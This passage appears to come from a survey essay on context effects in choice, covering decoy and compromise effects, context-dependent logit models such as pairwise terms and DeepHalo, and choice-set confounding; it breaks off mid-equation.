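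Query theory, a more specific version of this idea, holds that people decide by asking themselves for reasons on each side, and that the side they consider first gets more reasons. The wording of a problem can change which side comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) pooled experiments that tested this. Wording shifted choices by 0.92 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 30% and 70% of people picking an option. When experimenters changed the order in which people considered their reasons, the effect fell to 0.39, roughly the difference between 41% and 59%. Much of the effect of wording therefore seems to come from the order in which people consider reasons.

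People don't construct preferences from nothing, so an observer can learn something stable about a person whose choices also depend on the menu. Simonson had the students rate the importance of each attribute before they made any choices, and those ratings predicted their choices even after he allowed for decoys and compromises. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, describe a long-held view that if people construct preferences only because they lack settled ones, context effects should disappear once their preferences are stable.

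### The dispute over robustness

In 2014 two groups of researchers reported that the attraction effect was much harder to produce than textbooks suggested. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) points out that most successful experiments described products only with numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. Shoppers more often look at a television's picture than read a score for it. Frederick and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, and could not replicate any of the five.

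In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn report 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, using 23 types of product. They got a reliable result in 11, significantly fewer than they would expect from the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect much smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that they had designed their experiment to test an assumption of choice theory, and that the effect still appears when researchers recreate its essential conditions. People have to notice that the target dominates the decoy, and they must not already strongly prefer the target or the competitor. They may miss the dominance when the options are shown as photographs, and they may already have a strong preference when the products are familiar. The reply is a good defence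 of the effect as evidence against regularity, but it concedes most of what the critics said about shops, where many choices don't meet both conditions. In 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett had people choose between real films and found an attraction effect of about zero.

Later work has tried to explain why some studies find the attraction effect and others don't. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, propose that pictures can produce the effect if they show an attribute people perceive as an amount, such as length or brightness, but not if they show one such as colour or shape. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) attributes the mixed results to differences in how easy the options are to compare. The target benefits when people can easily see that it beats the decoy but find it hard to compare the decoy with the competitor.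 Numbers often create this imbalance, and pictures can too.

Two sets of results suggest that the decoy effect extends beyond tables of consumer products. Researchers have found it in ethical choices, including some in which the options were not described with numbers. In experiments published in 2025, it also occurred in larger choice sets. Two decoys worked better than one, but further decoys weakened the effect, and decoys did not help an option that was already the compromise.

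The effect also persists when the stakes are real, at least for gambles. Castillo paid people according to their choices and used stricter controls than earlier experimenters, and still found the effect, though it was smaller than in previous reports. A review of 460 tests of 15 context effects in marketing journals found that researchers seldom attached economic consequences to the choices. The attraction and compromise effects had the best support of the 15.

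*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis by Cai and Pleskac, covers 23 papers and 29,538 observations. It separates an option's share relative to one rival (its relative share) from its share of all choices (its absolute share). The similarity, attraction and compromise effects all robustly changed relative shares, so violations of IIA are well established. The attraction and compromise effects only weakly changed absolute shares, which are the shares that regularity restricts. For example, if A and B start at 50% each and a third option takes 10 percentage points from B, A's share rises relative to B's, which violates IIA, but A's absolute share stays at 50%, which is consistent with regularity.

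### When a context effect reverses an inequality

Expressing the measured context effects in logit units shows how close in utility two options must be for an effect to reverse a person's usual choice. In the logit model Simonson fitted to his students' choices, being the compromise added 0.63 to an option's utility, and dominating a decoy added 1.17, or 1.61 when students expected the class to evaluate them. The average gain of 9.2 percentage points that Huber and colleagues found is equivalent to adding about 0.37 to an option's utility, starting from an even split.

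The table applies these figures to the choice between A and C, where the difference in utility is 5w − 3. It treats each group's average shift as if it applied to one person, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Context effect | Added utility | Reverses the usual choice if the person would otherwise pick the other option less than | Width of the range of w it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average decoy (Huber and colleagues) | 0.37 | 59% of the time | 0.07 |
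| Compromise (Simonson) | 0.63 | 65% | 0.13 |
| Decoy (Simonson) | 1.17 | 76% | 0.23 |
| Decoy, with evaluation by the class (Simonson) | 1.61 | 83% | 0.32 |

Someone with a w of 0.2 prefers C to A by 2 points, and none of these effects would change that person's usual choice. Someone with a w of 0.5 prefers C by half a point, and any of the effects except the average decoy's could reverse that preference if it favoured A.

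A third option is most likely to change which of two options with similar utility a person chooses when the attributes appear as numbers in a table, the third option is visibly worse than just one of the others, and the person has no settled preference or expects to justify the choice. Someone comparing flats on a listings website fits this description much better than someone who has walked through both flats. Many people who judge AI outputs compare long texts rather than tables of numbers, so results from choices among beers or televisions are weak evidence about how large the effect would be for them.

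Changing the type of question, such as asking for a price instead of a choice, is riskier than changing the third option. In the first experiment with bets, people's prices contradicted their choices in almost half the pairs, whereas the decoys accounted for about one choice in 19 when students chose again. Those bets were designed to produce reversals, so the rate will be lower for ordinary options. But an observer with both prices and choices from the same person should check that they agree before using them to narrow the same set of possible utilities.

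## Adding interaction and context terms to the utility function

When a person's choices contradict each other, the observer can attribute the contradiction to mistakes, or decide that the utility function is too simple and add parameters to it. Some parameters describe how the features of a single option combine, and others describe how the options in a choice set affect one another. Either kind can make the utility function fit contradictory choices, but the observer has to estimate each new parameter from the person's choices.

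### When features of one option interact

Suppose a diner picks red wine with beef and white wine with fish. An additive utility function gives each dish and each wine its own number and adds them up:

U(meal) = u(dish) + u(wine)

Beef is in both meals on the first evening, so its utility cancels, and choosing red requires u(red) ≥ u(white). The fish's utility cancels on the second evening, and choosing white requires u(white) ≥ u(red). Both can hold only if the diner finds the two wines equally good with everything, which is clearly wrong. Yet the diner may rank the four possible meals in the same order every day. The formula wrongly assumes that a wine adds the same amount to any dish. Adding a bonus m for a wine that suits the dish solves the problem, as long as m is at least as large as the difference between u(red) and u(white).

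The bonus represents an attribute interaction, in which the value of one feature of an option depends on another feature of the same option. The textbook chapter *9.1 Preferences and Utility* gives the example of a flight and a hotel room for the same day, which are complements because one is of little use without the other. Two outings on the same day are substitutes for someone who would enjoy either but not both. An additive function assumes that there are no complements or substitutes.

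Adding interactions greatly increases the number of weights to infer. A utility function with ten attributes and no interactions has ten weights. Adding an interaction for each pair of attributes brings the total to 55, and adding one for every group of two or more brings it to 1,023. Shrinking the range of every parameter to a tenth takes about 33 perfect halvings of the parameter space with ten parameters, about 183 with 55, and about 3,400 with 1,023.

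Usually only a few attributes interact. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, imagine a buyer who wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. They represent these preferences with two tables, one with a number for each combination of make and body colour, and the other with a number for each combination of body colour and seat colour. A car's utility is the sum of its entries in the two tables. With three makes, three body colours and two seat colours, there are 18 cars. If one car's utility is fixed at zero, the two tables have 11 free numbers, compared with 17 when every car has its own utility and five when the function is additive.

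The entries in such tables are not unique. The observer could add a point to every red entry in the first table and subtract a point from every red entry in the second, and no car's utility would change. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, so these entries are not identifiable. Herin and colleagues select one set of entries by convention, requiring each part of the utility to average to zero over each of its attributes. To find out which attributes interact, their method starts with a term for every possible group of attributes and penalises the total weight on these terms, so that most drop out. It learns from people's overall ratings of options, which carry more information than choices.

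An observer who knows which attributes interact can ask about one group at a time. Gonzales and Perny, in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, do this by holding fixed the attribute that the groups share. Among red cars, for example, make and seat colour contribute separately to the buyer's utility, so the observer can measure them as if the function were additive. After repeating this for the other body colours, the observer asks a few questions that compare cars of different colours, to put the numbers on the same scale.

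The method of cuts still works because utility is still a weighted sum, with more terms. Each option still has the same utility in every choice set, so a logit model with interactions satisfies IIA.

### When a third flat changes the ranking

Interactions cannot help when the same two options change places. So far the flat-hunter has taken A, at (8, 2), over B, at (3, 8), and then C, at (6, 5), over A. These choices put w, the weight on space, between 6/11 (about 0.545) and 0.6. Now the property agent offers A and B again, along with a new flat, D, at (2, 7). D is smaller and more expensive than B. This time the flat-hunter takes B, so

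8 − 5w ≥ 2 + 6w, which means w ≤ 6/11.

Only w = 6/11 satisfies both this choice and the earlier ones. At that value A and B have equal utility, so the flat-hunter must have broken the tie differently on the two occasions. Adding interactions between space and cheapness would not remove the tie, because any function that gives A and B fixed utilities has to make them equal to fit both choices.

A decoy effect is a more believable explanation. Let v be a bonus that B receives whenever D is in the choice set. A parameter like this, which represents the influence of other options, is a context term. The choice of B now requires

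8 − 5w + v ≥ 2 + 6w, which means v ≥ 11w − 6.

Every w from 0.545 to 0.6 is possible again. But the observer now has two unknowns, and the feasible region has no upper limit on the bonus v. At w = 0.6, a bonus of 0.6 points would explain the choice, and so would a bonus of 100. The choice also no longer constrains w, because for each w some v would explain the choice.

To find an upper limit on v, the observer needs to see the bonus fail. Suppose A goes off the market and A′, at (9, 3), replaces it. The flat-hunter takes A′ from a choice set that also contains B and D. A′ has utility 3 + 6w, so

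3 + 6w ≥ 8 − 5w + v, which means v ≤ 11w − 5.

The bonus must now lie in a band one point wide, from 0 to 1 if w is 6/11 and from 0.6 to 1.6 if w is 0.6. This assumes that D helps B as much beside A′ as beside A. If the bonus could change with the third flat, the two choices would involve different bonuses, and the one in the first choice would again have no upper limit.

The observer could also assume a limit on the size of context effects from the start, which would make the choice evidence about w again. If experiments suggest that a decoy is never worth more than half a point, then the choice of B from {A, B, D} implies that w is at most 6.5/11, or about 0.591.

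When the person chooses repeatedly and the logit model holds, we can calculate v directly from the odds. For a flat-hunter with a w of 0.56 and a v of 0.5, the odds of choosing A over B are 1.17 to 1 without D and 0.71 to 1 with D. The natural logarithm of 1.17/0.71 is 0.5, which is the bonus. But a penalty of 0.5 for A would change the odds in the same way, so we can infer from the choices how much D shifts the gap in utility between A and B, but not which flat's utility changed.

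### A separate utility for every choice set

If D can affect B, any flat might affect any other, and pairs of flats might have effects that neither has alone. The universal logit model, which McFadden and two colleagues described in 1977, allows for all of this. It gives each option x a separate utility u(x | C) in each choice set C and applies the logit formula within each set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepHalo* that the model can match any choice probabilities, because the logarithm of an option's probability can serve as its utility. Because it can match any probabilities, it makes no prediction about a choice set the observer hasn't seen.

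The model becomes more useful when the observer splits each utility into effects of increasing complexity:

u(x | C) = v(x) + the sum of v(x | y) + the sum of v(x | y, z) + …

Here v(x) is the option's own utility. The first sum has a pairwise term for every other option y in the set, and the second has a joint term for every two other options y and z. Suppose B has a utility of 5 on its own, 4.8 beside A, 5.5 beside D and 5.6 beside both. The pairwise terms are −0.2 for A and 0.5 for D. Adding both to 5 gives 5.3, so the joint term for A and D is 0.3. Batsell and Polking (1985), in *A New Class of Market Share Models*, introduced an expansion of this kind to measure how competing products affect each other's shares, and Park and Hahn (1998), in *Direct Estimation of Batsell and Polking's Model*, found a simpler way to estimate it.

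Truncating the expansion gives a series of models, from the ordinary logit model to the universal one. The table shows how many free parameters each has when the options have no recorded attributes.

| Terms included | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Each option's own utility (ordinary logit) | 9 | 19 |
| Also pairwise terms | 89 | 379 |
| Also joint terms for two other options | 404 | 3,609 |
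| All terms (universal logit) | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

The ordinary model has nine parameters for ten options because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the observer can fix one utility at zero. The figure of 4,097 is the number of free probabilities across all choice sets. Ten options form 1,013 choice sets of two or more, and a set of J options has J − 1 free probabilities, since all J must add up to 1.

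With three options in total, the pairwise model and the universal model both have five parameters, and pairwise terms can reproduce any choice probabilities. So an experiment that always uses the same target, competitor and decoy can refute IIA, but testing whether pairwise terms are enough requires at least a fourth option.

### What it takes to learn the pairwise terms

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) keeps the pairwise terms and drops all higher-order terms. The resulting context-dependent random utility model assumes that the combined effect of several options on another is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption put an upper limit on the flat-hunter's bonus.

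The pairwise model allows extreme reversals. In one of the paper's examples, people choosing among *a*, *b* and *c* pick *a* 80% of the time and the others 10% each. Under IIA, they must pick *a* over *b* 89% of the time when those are the only two options. In the pairwise model, they can pick *b* over *a* 89% of the time, and *c* over *a* just as often, and still pick *a* 80% of the time when all three are available. This happens when *b* and *c* lower each other's utility so much that people usually choose *a* when both are present.

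This flexibility means that data from choice sets of a single size, such as pairs alone, never identify the model. Suppose every choice set has three flats, and B turns out to be 2 points better than expected. B could be worth 2 extra points on its own, or it could gain 1 point from each of the other two flats, whichever flats they are. Both explanations fit equally well, no matter how many three-way choices are observed. A single set of four can help, because B would gain 3 points there under the second explanation but still only 2 under the first.

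Choices between pairs reveal even less about the utilities. In a choice between flats A and B, the observer learns only the difference between their utilities, so if each flat raised the other's utility by the same amount, the choices would not change. Pairwise choices can still show that no fixed utilities fit the data. Some models of sports and games, for example, use pairwise terms to describe contests like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Such models may predict results well, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret the models' parameters without further assumptions.

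Data covering every choice set of two different sizes are enough to identify the model, unless the two sizes are pairs and the full set of options. With ten options, that combination gives only 54 equations for 89 unknowns, with one free probability from each of the 45 pairs and nine from the full set. Pairs and triples together give 285 equations. Complete coverage of two sizes is not always necessary, and the observer can check whether any particular list of choice sets identifies the model by calculating the rank of a matrix. The universal model, by contrast, is identified only if the data include every choice set.

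Once the data identify the model, estimation is straightforward. Its log-likelihood has a single peak, so standard software can find the best-fitting parameters. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the expected squared error, added up over all the parameters, is at most

c × (d − 1) / m

where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of observed choices. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many choices. The factor c depends on how large the true parameters could be, the size of the largest choice set and how well the choice sets separate the parameters from one another. It grows without limit as the data come close to not identifying the model. It also tends to rise with the number of options, since each choice involves only a few of the pairwise terms.

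To reduce the number of parameters, the researchers also propose giving each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them. Each pairwise term is then the dot product of one option's first list and the other option's second list. They tested this on 3,355 judgements in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the others. With 120 photographs, the full model has 14,279 parameters, while the version with lists of two numbers has 480. Models with short lists predicted new judgements better than the full model, which did better than the ordinary logit model. Because the choice sets were all triples, the parameters were not identifiable, and the researchers had to pick one solution by favouring small values. The fitted model can still be used to predict choices, but not to learn how much a particular photograph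 affects another.

### Testing whether context matters

The ordinary logit model is the special case of the pairwise model in which other options have no effect. An observer can therefore test IIA by fitting both models and comparing their likelihoods. The pairwise model always fits at least as well, so the observer rejects IIA only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If IIA is true and there are enough data, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom, where n is the number of options. With ten options, the pairwise model has 89 parameters and the logit model has nine, which gives 80 degrees of freedom.

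Seshadri and colleagues checked the test on simulated choices among six options. When IIA was true, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. When IIA was false, the test almost always detected this, even in fairly small samples. A similar test that compared the ordinary model with the universal one did much worse. The universal model has up to 129 parameters, compared with the pairwise model's 29. The test based on it rejected IIA far too often when IIA was true, unless the sample was large. So with limited data, an observer who allows for every possible context effect is likely to find some that don't exist.

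They then applied the pairwise test to surveys of travel around San Francisco, covering 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. The data record which forms of transport each traveller could use and which one they took. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10^-7, and the pairwise model predicted new choices better than the ordinary model. It also did better than mixed logit models, which divide people into groups with different but fixed preferences. But the travellers were not assigned their options at random, so rejecting IIA does not prove that the options changed anyone's preferences.

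### Context that changes the weights

Each pairwise term applies only to a particular pair of options, so the observer learns nothing from the bonus that D gives to B about a flat that comes on the market tomorrow. A model of a listings site with 1,000 flats would also need almost a million terms. The model can instead let the choice set change how much each attribute matters.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a model in which an option's value has two parts. The first depends on the option's attributes, with weights set by the background context. The second depends on how the option compares with each of the others in the choice set. The model accounts for several effects that experimenters had found, but they gave no method for estimating the weights from choices.

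Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, turned the idea about weights into a model that an observer can fit to data. In their linear context logit, the weight on each attribute is a base value plus an adjustment that depends on the average attributes of the options in the choice set. Someone choosing among fast-food restaurants, where average prices are low, might care more about quick service and less about the wine list than someone choosing among expensive restaurants. With d attributes, the model has d base weights and d² adjustment coefficients, since the average of each attribute can affect the weight on every attribute. Ten attributes need 110 parameters, however many options there are.

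A simplified version with one adjustment can explain all four of the flat-hunter's choices without giving B a bonus. Suppose the weight on space falls as the flats on offer get cheaper:

w = 0.55 − 0.02 × (average cheapness − 5)

| Choice set | Average cheapness | w | Chosen flat | Values of w that explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.55 | A | At least 0.545 |
| A, C | 3.5 | 0.58 | C | At most 0.6 |
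| A, B, D | 5.67 | 0.537 | B | At most 0.545 |
| A′, B, D | 6 | 0.53 | A′ | At least 0.455 |

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the agent shows A and B with a tiny flat, E, at (1, 9), which is cheaper than B. D is absent, so B gets no bonus, and an observer who has added only that context term will predict A. Under the changing weight, average cheapness rises to 6.33 and w falls to about 0.523, so the flat-hunter will take B. Because the changing weight depends only on averages, it cannot represent that B is better than D in every way while E is cheaper than B. The comparison part of Tversky and Simonson's model could represent this, but Tomlinson and Benson left it out.

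Identifying all the parameters requires at least d + 1 choice sets with sufficiently different averages. For two attributes, that means three sets whose averages do not lie on a straight line. If each of these sets also contains three flats that do not lie on a straight line, the data are sufficient.

Unlike a model with a pairwise term for each option, this one can sometimes be identified from pairs alone. Tomlinson and Benson found that it was for one collection of judgements about the shapes of US congressional districts. But with pairs, the result depends heavily on the assumption that attributes don't interact. Suppose the weight on space rises by k for each point of average quiet, and the weight on quiet rises by k for each point of average space. For two flats with space s₁ and s₂ and quiet q₁ and q₂, these adjustments change the difference in utility by

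k × (q₁ + q₂)/2 × (s₁ − s₂) + k × (s₁ + s₂)/2 × (q₁ − q₂) = k × (s₁q₁ − s₂q₂)

Adding an ordinary interaction, k × space × quiet, to a utility function that ignores context would give the same right-hand side. So an observer who only sees choices between pairs can't tell whether the flat-hunter's weights depend on which flats are available or whether the flat-hunter likes quiet more in a large flat. Choice sets of three or more flats can distinguish these explanations, because a third flat changes the averages without changing the first two flats.

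Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to seven datasets of choices from surveys and a hotel booking site, and in four of them it fitted significantly better than the ordinary logit model. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi. People whose ten kinds were oilier on average had a stronger dislike of oiliness. Each person's ten were picked at random from a list of 100, so the difference is unlikely to come from people who dislike oiliness being shown oilier sushi. But the effect was too small to be of practical use, and the model predicted people's favourites no better than the ordinary one did.

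In the hotel data, people were more willing to pay a high price when more of the hotels were on promotion. But the site chose which hotels to show, so the authors treat this link as a correlation and suggest testing it in an experiment. The model predicted these bookings slightly better than ordinary logit.

### Controlling how complex the effects can be

DeepHalo, a neural network by Zhang and colleagues, uses options' attributes and lets the observer decide how complex the context effects can be. Each layer averages information about all the options in the choice set and uses the average to adjust each option's utility. With one layer, other options can affect an option's utility only separately. A second layer adds joint effects of two other options, and each further layer raises the maximum number of options that can have a joint effect by one. A variant that squares the numbers between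 layers doubles this maximum with each added layer, so it needs fewer layers for large choice sets.

Earlier neural networks could also represent complex effects, but they mixed all levels together. Removing the complex effects after training doesn't work well. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the San Francisco shopping trips and then discarded everything beyond the joint effects of two options, its average loss was 1.61. DeepHalo trained with the same limit had a loss of 1.53. (The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice, so lower is better.)

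Even a perfect fit does not reveal every term in the expansion, because adding the same amount to all the utilities in a choice set leaves the choices unchanged. What the data can identify is the relative context effect, which is the effect of some options on the gap between two others. For D's effect on the gap between B and A, it is

[v(B | D) + v(B | A, D)] − [v(A | D) + v(A | B, D)]

This equals the change in the log odds of choosing B over A when D is added. In the flats example, it is v, the bonus for B. The observer can calculate it from choices between A and B with and without D, even though the four terms in the formula remain unknown.

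Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with invented market shares for four soft drinks. Half the buyers want a cola, and they almost always choose Pepsi over Coke when both are available. The other half usually choose 7-Up over Sprite.

| Drinks available | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up | Sprite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| 7-Up, Sprite | – | – | 90% | 10% |
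| Pepsi, 7-Up, Sprite | 50% | – | 45% | 5% |

Adding Pepsi lowers the odds of Coke to 7-Up from even to 1 to 50, so its effect on Coke relative to 7-Up is the logarithm of 0.02, or about −3.9. Its effect on 7-Up relative to Sprite is zero, because those odds stay at 9 to 1. After training on 2,000 simulated choices from each possible set, DeepHalo recovered Pepsi's negative effect on Coke. But as with the red and blue buses, every buyer could have a fixed ranking of the four drinks, so a large context term doesn't necessarily mean that anyone likes Coke less when Pepsi is available.

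On the shopping trips, DeepHalo had a loss of 1.5339 when Zhang and colleagues limited it to second-order terms and 1.5331 with no limit. By second-order they mean the joint effects of two other options, which Seshadri and colleagues would call third-order. Both versions typically gave the traveller's actual choice a probability of about 21.6%. These figures measure the model's fit to the trips it was trained on, where extra complexity can only help, so the tiny gain is good evidence that effects beyond Zhang and colleagues' second order hardly matter for these trips.

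Results on held-out trips suggest that pairwise terms account for most of the improvement in prediction. The table converts each model's loss into the probability that the model typically assigned to the actual choice.

| Model | Trips to work | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Pairwise terms | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| DeepHalo | 44.6% | 21.7% |

Pairwise terms account for 93% of DeepHalo's reduction in loss relative to ordinary logit on trips to work and 79% on shopping trips. Travelers chose among at most eight forms of transport, so more complex effects might matter more where choice sets are larger or more varied.

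The models in that table used only the list of available options. When options have recorded attributes, a more flexible utility function can achieve much of the improvement without any context terms. On 81,086 trips in London, the ordinary logit model had a loss of 0.864 and DeepHalo had 0.643. RUMnet, a neural network in which other options have no effect on an option's utility, had 0.683, about four-fifths of the improvement. On 275,609 hotel bookings, it achieved about half of the improvement. An observer who compared DeepHalo only with the ordinary logit model would credit context effects with improvements that a more flexible utility function could have produced without them.

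## When apparent context effects have another cause

An observer can mistake a rigid utility function for a context effect, and can make the same error when different people see different options. Suppose the property agent shows D, the small cheap flat, mostly to clients who say they are short of money, and these clients would prefer B to A even without seeing D. An observer who pools all the agent's clients will find that they choose B over A more often when D is on the list. The observer may then add a bonus for B to the utility function, even though D changed nobody's preference.

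Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this problem choice-set confounding. It can arise only if people's preferences differ and are related to the choice sets they see. If either condition fails, the people who see a given choice set choose from it, on average, as the whole population would.

### Cats, dogs and fish

In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog three times in four. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three times in four. Nobody ever chooses a fish. But three-quarters of dog people see a choice set that includes a fish, compared with a quarter of cat people. For every 16 people, the numbers are:

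| Animals on offer | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 1 | 9 | 7/10 |
| Either set, if everyone saw it | 4 | 12 | 5/8 |

Adding a fish to the options seems to raise the share of people choosing dogs by 20 percentage points. This violates regularity, which cannot happen when people have fixed preferences and the groups seeing each set are alike. Here the groups differ, and the true share choosing dogs is 5/8 with or without the fish.

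A model with context terms would treat the fish as a decoy for the dog. It would predict new choices well as long as the same kinds of people kept seeing the fish. But if a pet shop offered fish to everyone, the model would predict a dog share of 7/10 instead of the correct 5/8. Tomlinson and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 20 items. As choice sets matched people's tastes more closely, most of the models they tested got better at predicting held-out choices from the same source and worse at predicting choices from random sets. So accurate predictions on held-out data, the usual evidence for context models, can't rule out confounding.

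Without information about the choosers, nobody can tell the two explanations apart. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the pairwise model from the previous section also follows from assuming that context has no effect and that people who see D tend to like B more. This gives essentially the same formula as assuming that D raises B's utility.

### Travellers and hotel guests

The San Francisco travel surveys, a standard test for context models, show signs of confounding. Among 1,661 commuters with the same four ways to get to work, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. Having a bicycle available is unlikely to make driving more attractive. The surveys did not record choice sets directly, so researchers reconstructed them from facts about each traveller. They counted walking as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the traveller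 had a licence and the household had a car. People with different choice sets were therefore bound to differ in other ways.

To test whether apparent context effects had another cause, Tomlinson and colleagues measured how much context terms improved each model's log-likelihood, before and after letting preferences vary with the chooser's recorded traits.

| Choices | Gain from context terms, ignoring traits | Gain after including traits | p-value after including traits |
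|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to work | 85 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Shopping trips | 96 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 | Below 10^-10 |

In the travel data, most of the apparent context effect disappears, and the rest could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Context may still affect commuters, but these surveys are no longer good evidence that it does.

The hotel result is harder to interpret because the recorded traits, such as the number of adults and children in the party, can't capture everything that people want from a hotel. The remaining context effect could be real or could come from preferences that the traits miss.

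### Correcting for who saw what

To correct for this, the observer can estimate each person's chance of seeing the choice set they saw and weight their choice by one divided by that chance. In the pet example, cat people see the set without a fish with probability 3/4, so their three choices from it count as 4/3 each, or 4 in total. Dog people see it with probability 1/4, so their three choices count as 4 each, or 12 in total. The weighted group has the same mix of cat and dog people as the population, and the dog's share returns to 5/8.

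Reweighting requires everyone to have some chance of seeing every choice set. It also requires that, once the observer knows a person's recorded traits, nothing else about the person helps predict which set they saw. The second requirement is plausible if a recommender system picked the options and the observer has the same data as the system, but much less so if people found the options by browsing.

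When Tomlinson and colleagues reweighted the hotel bookings, high prices seemed to put people off much less, and the context effects involving price shrank but did not vanish. Their explanation is that the site already shows people hotels that suit them, so people pick the cheapest one, and price looks more important than it would in a random list. Every model also fit the reweighted choices much better. I would not conclude much from that, since reweighting changes which choices count most, and some choices are easier to predict than others.

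Another correction is to add the chooser's traits to the utility function as controls, as in the table above. This can recover individual preferences as well as averages, but only if the traits capture every relevant difference in preference and the formula is right. An observer can also combine controls with reweighting. The estimates are then noisier, but they remain valid if either method's assumptions are true.

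If the data don't include people's traits, their choice sets are still evidence about them. Someone whose recommendations are all romances probably likes romances. Tomlinson and colleagues group people with similar choice sets and fit a separate logit model to each group. This method assumes that people fall into distinct types and see more options that match their type, and it can only make predictions about people already in the data. It explained purchases at an online shop much better than a mixed logit model with the same number of groups, which inferred the groups from the choices alone.

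*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which hidden differences between people are linked to an attribute of the option they face. It asks people how likely they would be to choose the option in hypothetical situations, and assumes that the same hidden differences drive both their answers and their actual choices.

### Rational people can produce any choices

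In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, Wang (2026) considers what an observer can learn without traits, types or a formula for utility. Wang proves that if choice sets can depend on preferences, people with fixed rankings can generate any choice data. For each combination of choice set and chosen option in the data, there could be a group of people who like that option best and only ever see that set. Together, these groups would reproduce the data exactly.

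A violation of IIA or regularity across groups of people never proves by itself that anyone's preferences depend on context. That conclusion relies on different people seeing different sets. If the same person chooses differently from two sets, the observer can't attribute the difference to two types of people, though the person's tastes may have changed in between.

Wang's example is a food delivery app in a city with two popular restaurants, Aki (sushi) and Bella Napoli (pizza). Half the users prefer Aki and half prefer Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders. The app shows Chiyo to 90% of sushi lovers and 10% of pizza lovers, so the choices are:

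| Restaurants shown | Chose Aki | Chose Bella Napoli | Chose Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli | 5% of all users | 45% | – |
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 45% | 5% | 0% |

Aki's share is 0.1 among users who don't see Chiyo and 0.9 among those who do. If everyone saw the same restaurants, Aki's share would be 0.5 with or without Chiyo, so the difference is not a decoy effect, though it looks like a large one.

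### Bounds from the frequencies of choice sets

An observer who knows only the numbers in this table can get close to the truth by assuming that everyone has a fixed ranking. The users who chose Aki, from either list, all prefer it to Bella Napoli and make up 5% + 45% = 50% of users. The other 50% chose Bella Napoli and prefer it to Aki. So Aki's true share in a choice between the two is exactly 0.5.

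For all three restaurants, the observer can only find a range. It is certain that the 45% who chose Aki from the full list like it best, and that the 50% who chose Bella Napoli when Aki was available do not. The remaining 5% chose Aki without seeing Chiyo and might have preferred Chiyo. The share of people who like Aki best is therefore between 45% and 50%.

The same method bounds the proportion of people who would choose any option x from any choice set S, even a set nobody saw. The lower bound is the proportion of people who chose x from a set containing everything in S. The upper bound is 1 minus the proportion who chose some other member of S when x was available. Wang proves that the data don't imply a narrower range without further assumptions.

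The observer needs to know how often people see each set, as well as what they choose from it. Suppose only 2% of users saw Chiyo, and Aki's share was still 0.1 without Chiyo and 0.9 with Chiyo. The proportion who prefer Aki to Bella Napoli would then be (0.98 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.9) = 11.6%, not 50%.

Wang correctly says that the bounds cap the apparent decoy effect at zero, but this follows from the assumption of fixed rankings, under which no decoy can raise another option's share. The bounds show what the shares could be if there were no context effects, so they can't be used as evidence that there are none. If we drop the assumption, we know nothing about what users would have chosen from the list they didn't see. Aki's true share could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55 without Chiyo and from 0.45 to 0.95 with it, so the effect of showing Chiyo could be anything from a loss of 10 percentage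 points to a gain of 90.

### When several markets give an exact answer

Choices from several cities can turn the range into an exact answer under two further assumptions. The app must use the same rule for assigning choice sets in every city, and a person's chance of seeing a set must depend only on which option they would choose from it. Then, for each option in a set,

proportion who see the set and choose the option = chance that people who would choose it see the set × true share.

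The chances are the same in every city, while the true shares differ between cities but always add up to 1. Let x be 1 divided by the chance that someone who would choose Aki sees the two-restaurant list, and let y be the same for Bella Napoli. In the first city, 5% of users choose Aki from this list and 45% choose Bella Napoli. Suppose the figures in a second city are 6% and 36%. Then

0.05x + 0.45y = 1

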